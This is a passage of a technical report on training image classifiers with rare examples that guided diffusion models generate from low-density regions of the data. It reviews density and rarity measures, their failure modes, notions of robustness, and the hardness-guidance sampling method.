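# Training classifiers on hard examples that generative models draw from low-density regions of the data

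## What does it mean to generate hard training examples from sparse regions of the data?

An image classifier learns from a large set of labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. Most pictures in such a set are typical: a dog with a frisbee, a person on a skateboard, a cow on grass. Classifiers handle these well but make more mistakes on unusual pictures, such as a dog beside a spoon or a cow beside a clock. A generative model, a program that produces new pictures resembling its training set, can make more of these unusual pictures. The proposal is to steer the model towards them, label the pictures it generates, and train the classifier on them together with the original data.

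In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse vision models recognise objects that appear in unusual combinations. They took COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object, and counted which objects appear together more or less often than expected by chance. Across the modern vision models they compared, scores on the same kind of object were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower when it appeared with unusual objects than with its usual ones. More training data did not eliminate the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion. The team also rendered artificial scenes with combinations that COCO never contains. People who listed what they saw found the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it stood alone and in 97.3% of scenes with these combinations.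 A classifier built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

The same team then pasted objects into training images alongside things they rarely appear with, and added a small number of generated odd scenes late in training. The classifier's score rose from 67.0% to 97.0%. This is weaker evidence for the proposal than it appears, because pasting in objects at random had already reached 96.0%, and the test scenes came from the same generator as the added training scenes. On real COCO photographs, the gap shrank from 5.5 points to 3.9, compared with 4.1 for random pasting.

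Older work gives more reason for caution. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of 30 familiar objects in random positions and showed the renders to Inception-v3, a Google classifier. It recognized a school bus from the front but failed when the bus lay on its roof. For the median object, it got about 3% of the poses right. Training on the failed poses did not carry over well to other objects of the same class. Each class had only one 3D model, so the network may have learned just that object. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) found that unusual poses lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5% across 38 networks, and by 14.5% for the best one, which had learned from a very large dataset. So more data helps with poses, even if it did little for the cow and the clock.

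### Density, manifold and tail

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and so a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Pick a point there at random and the picture is static. The realistic pictures form a thin set inside the space, the data manifold. The data distribution is the rule of chance that governs which pictures turn up and how often, and the density $p(x)$ measures how thickly it places examples around a given picture $x$. A low-density region is a part of the manifold where the distribution puts few examples, and a realistic picture from such a region is a rare example. Many papers call it a minority sample. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, give a definition that amounts to

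$$R = \{x \in M : p(x) < \delta\},$$

where $M$ is the manifold and $\delta$ a small threshold. Somebody has to choose $\delta$, since no natural edge marks where the typical ends.

Both conditions in the definition are needed. A generator optimized only for low density could produce static, which also has very low density. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) makes the same distinction between atypical examples, which the process behind the data occasionally produces, and outliers, which fall outside that process. Low density must also be defined relative to a particular distribution. In Park and Um's example, a picture of a dog on a white background may have low density under a generator because its training set had few such pictures, even though the picture is not unusual in the world at large.

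People in machine learning usually say such lopsided data has a long tail, and they use the phrase in two senses. The tail can consist of whole classes with few examples, such as an uncommon species in a wildlife dataset. It can also consist of the rare examples within a class, even a large one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, illustrate the second sense with photographs of lobsters, some plain and some hard to pick out from a cluttered background. They draw on Vitaly Feldman's theory, in which every class is a mixture of a few large subpopulations and many small ones. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, also mean the tail within each class, which is the main concern of low-density generation.

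Counting labels reveals which classes are rare, so the classifier can be shown those classes more often, but it does not reveal which examples are rare within a class. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on a system that finds vehicles in laser scans of the road. About 96% of the vehicles in the data were between three and seven metres in size. A detector trained on every available label scored 0.900 on these vehicles and 0.602 on larger ones. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. Both groups have the label "vehicle", so balancing the classes would not narrow the gap.

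### Rare and hard

An example is rare relative to a distribution. It is hard relative to a classifier, which may misclassify it, classify it with low confidence or learn it late in training. Many examples are both rare and hard, as with the overturned school bus, but neither property implies the other.

An example that is rare in the data can be easy for one model and hard for another. Some objects, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never appear together in a photograph in COCO's training set. On Gairola and colleagues' scenes with such combinations, Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, scored 92.4 before any further training, compared with 93.3 on scenes with typical combinations. The DINOv3 classifier with standard training scored 62.6 on the rare combinations and 89.7 on the typical ones. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023)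 makes the general point that a road scene can be missing from the development data and still cause the system no difficulty.

Distant cars are common on the road, but they are hard to detect because only a handful of laser points come back from each one. A pedestrian almost hidden behind a van also gives the detector little information. Jiang and colleagues argue that more data cannot help much in these cases because the information is missing from the input. Errors on rare objects, by contrast, come from a lack of examples, which can be fixed.

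They tested this by letting different methods choose which 1,268 tracks (a track is one object followed over time) people should label next. Large vehicles made up 2.6% of the tracks chosen at random and 13.7% of those chosen because five copies of the detector disagreed about them. When they excluded objects that were more than 50 metres away or had few laser points, the second share rose to 24.6%. So much of what confuses a detector is merely far away or hidden. A method that used the true labels to find the detector's mistakes and weak guesses favoured these distant or hidden objects, and training on them did not help.

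An example can also be hard because its label is wrong. Li and colleagues show a picture of a crab labelled "lobster". A classifier that learns the tail well should disagree with this label, and so be counted as wrong. A generator that targets whatever the classifier gets wrong will tend to produce such mislabelled examples along with the truly rare ones. Generating hard examples from sparse regions is therefore a narrower aim than generating hard examples in general.

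### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most recent attempts use a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into an example by removing the noise in many small steps. Training runs the other way. The forward process takes a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes in more and more Gaussian noise, which is random numbers with a bell-shaped spread, until after $T$ steps only noise remains. The mixture at any step $t$ has a simple form:

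$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;n .$$

Here $n$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $n$.

To generate a picture, one draws pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step the network's prediction yields a mean $\mu(x_t,t)$ for the slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by a covariance $\Sigma$:

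$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t,t) + \Sigma^{1/2} z .$$

Halfway through, $x_t$ is still a noisy mess, but the network's guess $\hat{n}$ at the noise already implies a guess at the finished picture. Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{n}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

This estimate is blurry in the early steps and sharpens later. It is useful because most networks that could judge an image's class or rarity were trained on clean images and perform poorly on noisy ones.

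Guidance adds one more term to the backward step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t,t) + \Sigma^{1/2} z + \eta_t\, g(x_t,t).$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of a score, the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the score fastest, and $\eta_t$ sets the strength of the push in that direction. The score could measure how much the picture looks like a spaniel, but here it is some measure of rarity. The push is necessary because an unguided diffusion model reproduces the distribution of its training data, so it rarely generates pictures from sparse regions. The generator does not need retraining. If the push is too strong, the picture leaves the manifold of realistic images.

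Sehwag and colleagues considered two other families of generator, judging them by the models of 2022. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures, covered the distribution poorly, so their pictures of its sparse regions were bad or missing. Autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, covered the distribution well but produced less realistic pictures.

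### Three things called robustness

Training on generated rare examples is usually said to make a classifier more robust. But "robust" covers at least three abilities, and a method can improve one without changing the others.

One measure is accuracy on rare cases. The data distribution is the same as in training, but the evaluation covers only its low-density part, such as Waymo's large vehicles or COCO photographs with unusual combinations of objects. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, the quantity of interest is the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over examples whose density $p(x)$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

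Another is accuracy under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. One then averages $\mathcal{L}$ over a new distribution $q$ instead of $p$, where $q$ might reflect a different city, a new camera or rain. Classifiers' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of shift. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic distortions that are unlikely to appear in vision models' training data, the best models now match or beat human observers overall, although people still outperform most models on some distortions. But on Gairola and colleagues' scenes, a strong classifier lost 31 points while people's accuracy barely fell, so models do not match people under every shift.

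A distribution shift can make rare examples common. Snow-covered road signs are rare in pictures from California but common in Norway in January, so a classifier that has learned to handle the rare Californian cases will do better in Norway. Generating more rare examples can help with such a shift, provided the shift is toward the kinds of rare examples that the generator added. If the original data never contained a distortion, there are no rare examples of it for the generator to add to.

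The last is accuracy under small worst-case perturbations. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker has altered very slightly in the most damaging way, so that, for instance, the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered in this way within a fixed limit, while clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy depends on the worst input in a tiny neighbourhood of each ordinary one, rather than on an average over odd inputs. The word "adversarial" is also used for larger changes. Alcorn and colleagues called their overturned buses "adversarial poses" because they had searched for poses that caused errors, although turning a bus upside down is a large and obvious change.

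Adversarial training is the standard defence against such perturbations. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, state it in its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

The training set has $n$ pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ (this $n$ is unrelated to the noise above). The classifier is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is all its adjustable weights. $S(x_i)$ is the set of permitted alterations, meaning every input $x_i'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the usual choice lets every pixel value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner $\max$ represents an attacker looking for the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer $\min$ represents a defender adjusting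 the weights to reduce that worst loss. In practice, a few gradient steps approximate the inner search, which has to start again whenever the weights change.

People compare guided generation with adversarial training because both produce examples that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Adversarial training changes an existing picture by at most $\varepsilon$, which is too little to turn a cat into a dog, so the picture can keep its label. A guided diffusion model starts from noise and may end far from every training picture, where the intended label could be wrong. Diffusion models also have an established use within adversarial training, where they supply ordinary extra pictures that the attacker then alters. This use does not search for rare examples, so its success is weak evidence of their value.

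Sehwag and colleagues expected their method to improve robustness but did not measure whether it did. The drawbacks are easier to see. Park and Um list the extra computation at every guided step as a limitation of their method. Gairola and colleagues kept only 44.6% of the scenes they rendered, after checking for missing or unwanted objects and discarding some scenes to equalize numbers. A classifier may also lose accuracy on typical inputs when its training set contains many unusual ones. The question is which of the three abilities generated rare examples can improve, and whether the improvement justifies these drawbacks.

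## How can one tell that an example lies in a low-density region?

Nobody knows the true density $p(x)$ of photographs, so one has to estimate it to find low-density regions. Low likelihood under a generative model is a poor sign that a picture is rare, even though training raises the likelihood of the pictures in the training set.

### The generator's own likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a flow, a type of generative model that gives an exact likelihood for any picture. It assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10's own pictures, although a model trained on horses, dogs and trucks should give house numbers very low likelihoods.

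Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to store each pixel value using the model, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 and the house-number images 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so the model's density is about $2^{3300}$ times as high at a typical house-number image as at a typical CIFAR-10 image.

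The same result held for two other kinds of generative model and for other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and new pictures of clothing 2.958, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

A flow maps each picture to a point in a space with a simple Gaussian distribution. The picture's likelihood is the density at that point multiplied by a factor for how much the map stretches space around the picture. The stretch factor can't be the only reason house numbers got higher likelihoods, even though it was much larger for them. When Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow so that the factor was the same for every picture, house numbers still had higher likelihoods. For this simpler version, they traced the result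 to the location and spread of the two datasets' pixel values and the curvature of the model's density.

Diffusion models have a similar problem. Sehwag and colleagues estimated the likelihood of 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, under their diffusion model. The estimates correlated poorly with two measures of how far a picture lies from its nearest neighbours. This alone doesn't show that the likelihoods are misleading, because the neighbour-based measures could be wrong instead. But they also tried DenseFlow, a flow with very good likelihood figures on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.4 under DenseFlow, while sketches, which the training data hardly contain, had 1.2, meaning their likelihood was far higher.

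*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a sampler that looks for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood. It runs the usual noisy process down to a chosen step, then continues without randomness towards an approximation of the most likely finished image. Depending on the step chosen, the result is a blank image, a blurry photograph or a cartoon-like drawing, although the training sets contained no cartoons. In a test on CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the image from this sampler.

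They also blurred 192 photographs of faces by different amounts, and blurring always raised the likelihood. Across the whole set, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information a picture contains, which they measured by the size of its compressed file. That figure is somewhat inflated, because six in every seven pictures were blurred copies, and blur changes both quantities at once. Still, it suggests that a search for low likelihood would find pictures full of fine detail, such as a dog on gravel, whether or not the dog is unusual.

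### When the density is right and still misleads

Part of the explanation needs no neural network. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance $r$ from the centre, with $D = 3072$, the log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2},$$

which is highest at the centre. But $r^2$ is the sum of 3,072 squared draws that average 1 each. Samples therefore have $r^2$ near 3,072 and $r$ near 55. At that radius the log-density is $3072/2 = 1536$ nats below its value at the centre (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), so the centre is $e^{1536}$ times as dense as the places where samples turn up.

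Samples nevertheless almost never come from near the centre, because that region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. The product of the two peaks at a radius of about 55, and almost every sample lies between 53 and 58. The blank and blurry pictures that Karczewski and colleagues found may resemble the centre in this respect, since each has a very high density but there are far fewer of them than there are detailed pictures.

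*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes one fix, the typicality test, which checks whether a picture's log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density rather than whether it is high. The test correctly treats the centre of the Gaussian as an outlier, but it does not solve another problem with density, which affects low values as much as high ones.

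Let $x$ be a number between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the rare value. Now record the same quantity as $u = x^4$. Every $x$ gives exactly one $u$ and can be recovered from it, so no information is lost. The rule for changing coordinates is to divide the density by the local stretch:

$$p_u(u) = \frac{p_x(x)}{|du/dx|} = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}.$$

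This gives a density of about 0.62 at $x = 0.9$ and 50 at $x = 0.1$, so 0.9 now looks like the rare value. The probabilities have not changed, and the chance that $x$ falls between 0.09 and 0.11 is still 0.004. But this interval is 0.02 wide in $x$ and only about 0.00008 wide in $u$, so the same probability is spread over a much shorter interval and the density is higher.

A photograph can also be described in many ways, such as by its pixel values, the coefficients in a JPEG file, or the features that a neural network computes from it, and its density depends on the description. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any continuous ranking of pictures, some reversible re-description makes their densities follow that ranking. Even if the overall distribution has to stay the same, for instance a standard Gaussian, a re-description can swap the densities of a typical point and an atypical one.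 Another re-description makes the density equal everywhere, so the typicality test fails too. These results hold even for a model that has learned the density perfectly, so a better generator would not help.

These are existence proofs, and their re-descriptions are contrived, since nobody stores photographs that way. But pixel values are also somewhat arbitrary. They depend on how the manufacturer tuned the camera's sensor, how software processed the image and how much somebody shrank it. We have no particular reason to expect density in pixel coordinates to match what people consider unusual, and the house numbers and sketches suggest that it does not.

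Le Lan and Dinh favour measures that make their assumptions explicit, such as a ratio $p(x)/b(x)$ between the data's density and that of some background distribution $b$. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, but somebody has to choose $b$. Most work on rare examples instead picks a representation in which similar pictures lie close together and looks for sparse regions there.

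### Distances between features

The representation usually comes from a feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns a picture $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, its embedding $\phi(x)$. Distances between embeddings match people's sense of similarity much better than distances between pixels do. Sehwag and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, with mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ for class $y$. Their hardness score is the negative log-likelihood of a picture's embedding under the Gaussian for its class:

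$$H(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(\phi(x)-\mu_y)^{\top}\Sigma_y^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_y) + \ln\det\Sigma_y + m\ln 2\pi\Big].$$

The first term is a squared distance from the class average, in which a deviation counts for less if the class varies a lot in that direction. The determinant term is the same for every picture in a class, so the ranking within a class depends only on the distance. This term is larger for classes whose embeddings spread widely, which raises the score of every picture in those classes.

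A single Gaussian is a crude description of a class that contains several subpopulations, as in Feldman's theory. Suppose that lobsters on plates form one cluster of embeddings and lobsters on the seabed form another. The class average then lies between them, and a strange picture that resembles neither could get a low hardness score. The score also depends on the label. Even an ordinary picture of a crab gets a high score if it is labeled "lobster", because its embedding lies far from the lobster average.

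Average nearest-neighbour distance avoids both problems. Let $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ be the $k$ pictures in a reference set whose embeddings lie closest to that of $x$. The measure is

$$A_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_{(i)})\big\rVert .$$

An example's distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space can be measured without labels and without assuming anything about the shape of a class. Sehwag and colleagues use $k=5$. The measure's drawback is that some parts of the feature space are naturally more spread out than others. If pictures of restaurants vary more than pictures of zebras, an ordinary restaurant may lie further from its neighbours than an odd zebra does.

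The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around a picture with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, and $d_k(o)$ the distance from a neighbour $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The standard definition has two steps:

$$\rho_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\big\{d_k(o),\ \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(o)\rVert\big\}\right]^{-1},$$

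$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)} .$$

Here $\rho_k$ is a local density, the inverse of a picture's typical distance to its neighbours. The maximum keeps the density from becoming extremely large when two pictures nearly coincide. A factor near 1 means that the picture's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. If a picture lies 2 units from its neighbours while they lie 1 unit from theirs, the factor is about 2.

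Both neighbour-based measures can miss small, tight groups. If a dataset contains 30 nearly identical photographs of the same overturned bus, each has 29 close neighbours. Its average distance to its five nearest neighbours is therefore small, and its outlier factor over 20 neighbours (the number Sehwag and colleagues use) is about 1. The hardness score would probably still flag these photographs, since they lie far from the average bus.

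On real ImageNet photographs, Sehwag and colleagues found that the hardness score rises with the other two measures. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because if the feature extractor represents a picture badly, all three measures will be unreliable. When they tested whether their generated pictures came from sparse regions, they repeated the neighbour-based measurements with two other networks and reached the same conclusion. But all the networks were image classifiers, which tend to rely heavily on texture and background. The team acknowledge that removing the background can greatly change a picture's likelihood in feature space, even if the object in front is ordinary.

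They also noticed that some of the rare pictures they generated had nearest neighbours from other classes. They think this is because the extractor was trained on too few examples from sparse regions to represent them well. If so, these measures are least reliable for the rare pictures they are meant to find.

### Scores from denoising and from stretch

The minority score, from *Don't Play Favorites* (2023), uses a diffusion model without computing its likelihood. One mixes noise into a picture $x_0$ up to some step $t$ and computes the model's estimate $\hat{x}_0$. The score is the average distance between the original and the estimate over many draws of the noise:

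$$M_t(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(x_0,\ \hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)\big].$$

Many pictures could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the estimate is roughly their average, weighted by probability. If the original shows a woman in an odd hat, the noise hides the hat and the model fills in something more common, such as hair, so the distance between the original and the estimate is large. For an ordinary portrait, the estimate is almost the same as the original.

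The minority score depends on the distance $d$. With pixel differences, the score tracked a picture's brightness, so *Don't Play Favorites* uses LPIPS, a distance between the internal features of a pretrained network. The score therefore inherits the biases of LPIPS, which determines what differences count, and of the diffusion model, which determines what is common based on its training set.

JEPA-SCORE uses the rule for changing coordinates in reverse. For the earlier density $2x$, recording the quantity as $u = x^2$ gives a stretch of $2x$, so the new density is $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere. A map that flattens a distribution this way must stretch the dense parts and squeeze the sparse ones, so we can read the original density off its stretch.

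In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue that joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of vision encoders, learn such a map without anyone intending it. JEPA training aims to make the embeddings of two altered versions of the same picture (two different crops, say) predict each other. It also aims to spread out the embeddings of different pictures, because otherwise the network could give every picture the same embedding. Balestriero and colleagues treat this spreading as a push towards a Gaussian distribution. In many dimensions a Gaussian is nearly uniform over the surface of a sphere, as the calculation with radius 55 illustrates, so the encoder has flattened the distribution of its training pictures.

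To measure the stretch, let $J_\phi(x)$ be the encoder's Jacobian at $x$, the table of how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ are the stretch factors along $r$ perpendicular directions. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\log\sigma_i\big(J_\phi(x)\big).$$

A low score indicates a sparse region, whereas on the other measures a high value does. In the one-dimensional example, the only stretch factor is $2x$, and the score equals the log-density exactly.

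Balestriero and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with a known density and found that its scores correlated with the true density at between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. The true density of photographs is unknown, so the evidence there is that the rankings look sensible. Among ImageNet's bird classes, birds in flight score higher than seated ones. Pictures of galaxies score well below ImageNet photographs, whereas Glow wrongly scored house numbers above the photographs it was trained on.

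The formula is exact only for an encoder that has fully minimised its training loss, which real encoders have not. Their embeddings also need not be Gaussian. *LeJEPA* (2025) adds a training term to make them Gaussian, which suggests that the usual recipes do not guarantee it. The score also depends on how pixels are recorded, because the singular values compare distances between embeddings with distances between pixel values. Even a perfect JEPA-SCORE would therefore be a density in a particular choice of coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh's objection would apply to it. The encoder's insensitivity to crops and similar changes probably reduces the problem in practice, but no theorem establishes by how much.

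### How much the measures disagree

Park and Um ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by average nearest-neighbour distance and by JEPA-SCORE, and compared the 25 rarest pictures on each list. The rarest pictures by neighbour distance are spread over the classes, whereas 60% of the rarest by JEPA-SCORE, computed with the DINOv2 encoder, are birds and 24% are planes. Many of the birds are ostriches and many of the planes are stealth aircraft.

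DINOv2 learned from 142 million varied images, so Park and Um take its score as a guide to what is rare in the world rather than in one dataset. Ostriches and stealth aircraft fit that reading fairly well. However, if the percentages refer to the 25 pictures, as they seem to, they amount to 15 birds and 6 planes, which is weak evidence for a general claim. Pictures that stand out only within CIFAR-10 also matter if the aim is to help a classifier that learns from CIFAR-10, because the relevant gaps are the ones in that dataset. A frog in an odd position may then be more useful than another ostrich. Anyone who used JEPA-SCORE to choose extra training pictures would have to rank each class separately, or most of the additions would be birds.

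The measures also disagree about generated pictures. Park and Um computed the average JEPA-SCORE of ordinary samples from a diffusion model and of samples made with the method of Sehwag and colleagues, which raises the hardness score. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the average was −221.67 for the ordinary samples and −138.71 for the samples meant to be rare. For ImageNet, the averages were −102.01 and −71.82. A lower score means a rarer picture, so by this measure the samples meant to be rare were more typical than the ordinary ones. This does not show that the hardness score is wrong, because JEPA-SCORE is the measure that Park and Um themselves optimise. But a claim that a method generates rare examples is incomplete without the measure of rarity used.

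### Do the rare pictures coincide with the errors?

A rarity measure is useful for training a classifier to the extent that it picks out pictures the classifier gets wrong and could learn from. There is little evidence on this. Sehwag and colleagues sorted photographs from eight ImageNet classes by hardness score, and the high-scoring ones do look more difficult, but that is an impression, not an error rate. They also found that lowering a classifier's confidence in the right class produces about the same range of hardness scores as raising the score directly. This links the score to confidence, but the link is somewhat circular because both come from the same kind of embedding. The network's final layer is likely to misclassify a picture that lies far from its class average, almost by construction, but a different classifier might have no trouble with it. Balestriero and colleagues suggest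 that JEPA-SCORE could show whether a model is ready for a new kind of data, but they report no error rates either.

Rarity is probably only loosely connected to difficulty at best, since rare examples can be easy and common ones hard. A simple, direct test would be to score a set of real, correctly labelled test pictures for rarity with one network, sort each class into groups by score, and measure the error rate of an unrelated classifier in each group. If errors rose steeply with rarity, the score would be a good guide to which pictures to generate. If they barely rose, much of the effort would go into generating pictures that the classifier already classifies correctly.

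Someone who mainly wants to find errors could track how a classifier's predictions for each example change during training, instead of estimating density. This measures hardness directly, but it also picks up the distant cars and the mislabeled crabs.

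## How is a diffusion model steered towards low-density regions?

The simplest way to get rare pictures from a diffusion model is rejection sampling. This method leaves the generator unchanged, generates pictures as usual, measures how rare each one is, and discards those that are too typical. But if only one in a hundred unguided pictures is rare enough, 99% of the computing is wasted.

Sehwag and colleagues measured this waste on ImageNet by timing how long one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, takes to produce 5,000 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels with hardness scores in a given range. For scores between 200 and 240, rejection took 1.99 days and their guided sampler took 1.88. For scores between 240 and 280, the times were 5.74 and 2.03 days. For the hardest range, 280 to 320, they were 16.79 and 2.78 days, or 290 and 48 seconds per picture. The guided sampler also slows down as the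 target gets rarer, presumably because some of its pictures still miss the range.

### Away from the class average, but not too far

The sampler, which this report calls "hardness guidance", starts from a generator that takes a class label $y$ as input and adds two pushes to each denoising step. The class push moves the image away from the average of its class, and the realism push keeps it looking like a photograph.

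The class push follows the gradient of a contrastive loss, built from the hardness score $H$:

$$L_1(x,y) = \log\frac{e^{H(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{H(x,j)/\tau}} .$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates them. The fraction compares how badly the picture fits its own class with how badly it fits every class. Static fits all classes badly, but the fraction does not change if every hardness score rises by the same amount, so the formula does not favor pictures that resemble no class.

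The hardness score has to work on noisy pictures because it steers sampling at every step. Sehwag and colleagues therefore use a classifier that also takes the step number as input, and they extract the training pictures' features separately for each noise level. Near the start of sampling, where a picture is almost pure noise, these features hardly vary, which makes the inverse covariance in the score huge and the gradients unstable. They avoid this by replacing the inverse covariance with the identity matrix, which reduces the score to half the squared distance from the class average, plus a constant.

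With that simplification one can work out where the class push points. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $\phi$ is

$$\nabla_{\phi} L_1 = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{C} w_j\,\mu_j - \mu_y\Big),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average embedding of class $j$ and $w_j$ is that class's share of the sum in the loss. So a spaniel moves from the spaniel average towards a blend of the averages of other classes. The sampler does not search for empty places in the feature space. It leaves the middle of the class, and the places it reaches are sparse because few training pictures lie that far out.

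If the class push is strong, it overwhelms the generator and the pictures fall apart. The generator is also least accurate in sparse regions, having seen few examples there. To counter this, Sehwag and colleagues train a discriminator, a classifier with only two classes, synthetic (0) and real (1). With $H'$ for its hardness score, the realism push raises

$$L_2(x) = -\log\frac{e^{H'(x,1)/\tau}}{e^{H'(x,0)/\tau}+e^{H'(x,1)/\tau}},$$

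which grows as the picture comes to fit the real class better than the synthetic one. The full backward step is

$$x_{t-1} = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla^{*}L_1(x_t,y) + \beta\,\Sigma\,\nabla^{*}L_2(x_t).$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ come from the generator as before, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strengths of the two pushes (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha_t$ of the noise schedule). The star marks a gradient that has been normalised so that its largest entry is 1. Raw gradients are often tiny, and their size fluctuates from step to step, so without normalisation a good value of $\alpha$ at one step could be useless at another. The last step adds neither noise nor guidance.

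Each push is small compared with the fresh noise added at the same step. If the variance at some step is 0.01, the noise shifts a typical pixel value by about 0.1, while a push with $\alpha = 0.5$ shifts it by at most 0.005. But the noise changes direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the push can keep much the same direction for many of the 250 steps and so add up.

Sehwag and colleagues varied the two strengths one at a time. With $\beta$ at 0, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 shifted the whole distribution of hardness scores upwards. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 2 improved precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the region occupied by real ones. They chose 0.5 for both, which they describe as a modest compromise between hardness and realism.

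With these settings they generated 50,000 guided ImageNet samples and compared them with real validation photographs and unguided samples. The unguided samples had almost the same spread of densities as the photographs. The guided samples came from sparser regions according to the hardness score, the average nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor, with the largest difference in nearest-neighbour distance. These measurements used a different network from the one that guided the sampler, so the sampler did more than exploit the quirks of a single network.

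They also generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, one with guidance and one without, to see what guidance changed. Sometimes the guided picture had different colours or brightness, a closer zoom, another viewpoint or a new background. A new viewpoint could produce an overturned school bus, for example. A change in brightness also raises the hardness score, but a classifier probably learns less from it.

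An approach that needs less computation would be to leave the sampling process unchanged and soften the class label, for example to 80% spaniel and 20% all other classes. Similar changes to labels had made the images from an older generator, BigGAN, more varied. When Sehwag and colleagues tried this on a diffusion model, image quality fell quickly.

The reported timings leave out the time needed to generate the synthetic pictures that the discriminator learns from. For ImageNet there were 1.2 million of these, as many as there are training photographs. If each took one second, generating them would take 14 days on a single processor, which is about the time guidance saves on 5,000 pictures in the hardest range. This only has to be done once, so the method makes much more sense for someone who wants hundreds of thousands of rare pictures than for someone who wants a few thousand.

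### Using one classifier for both pushes

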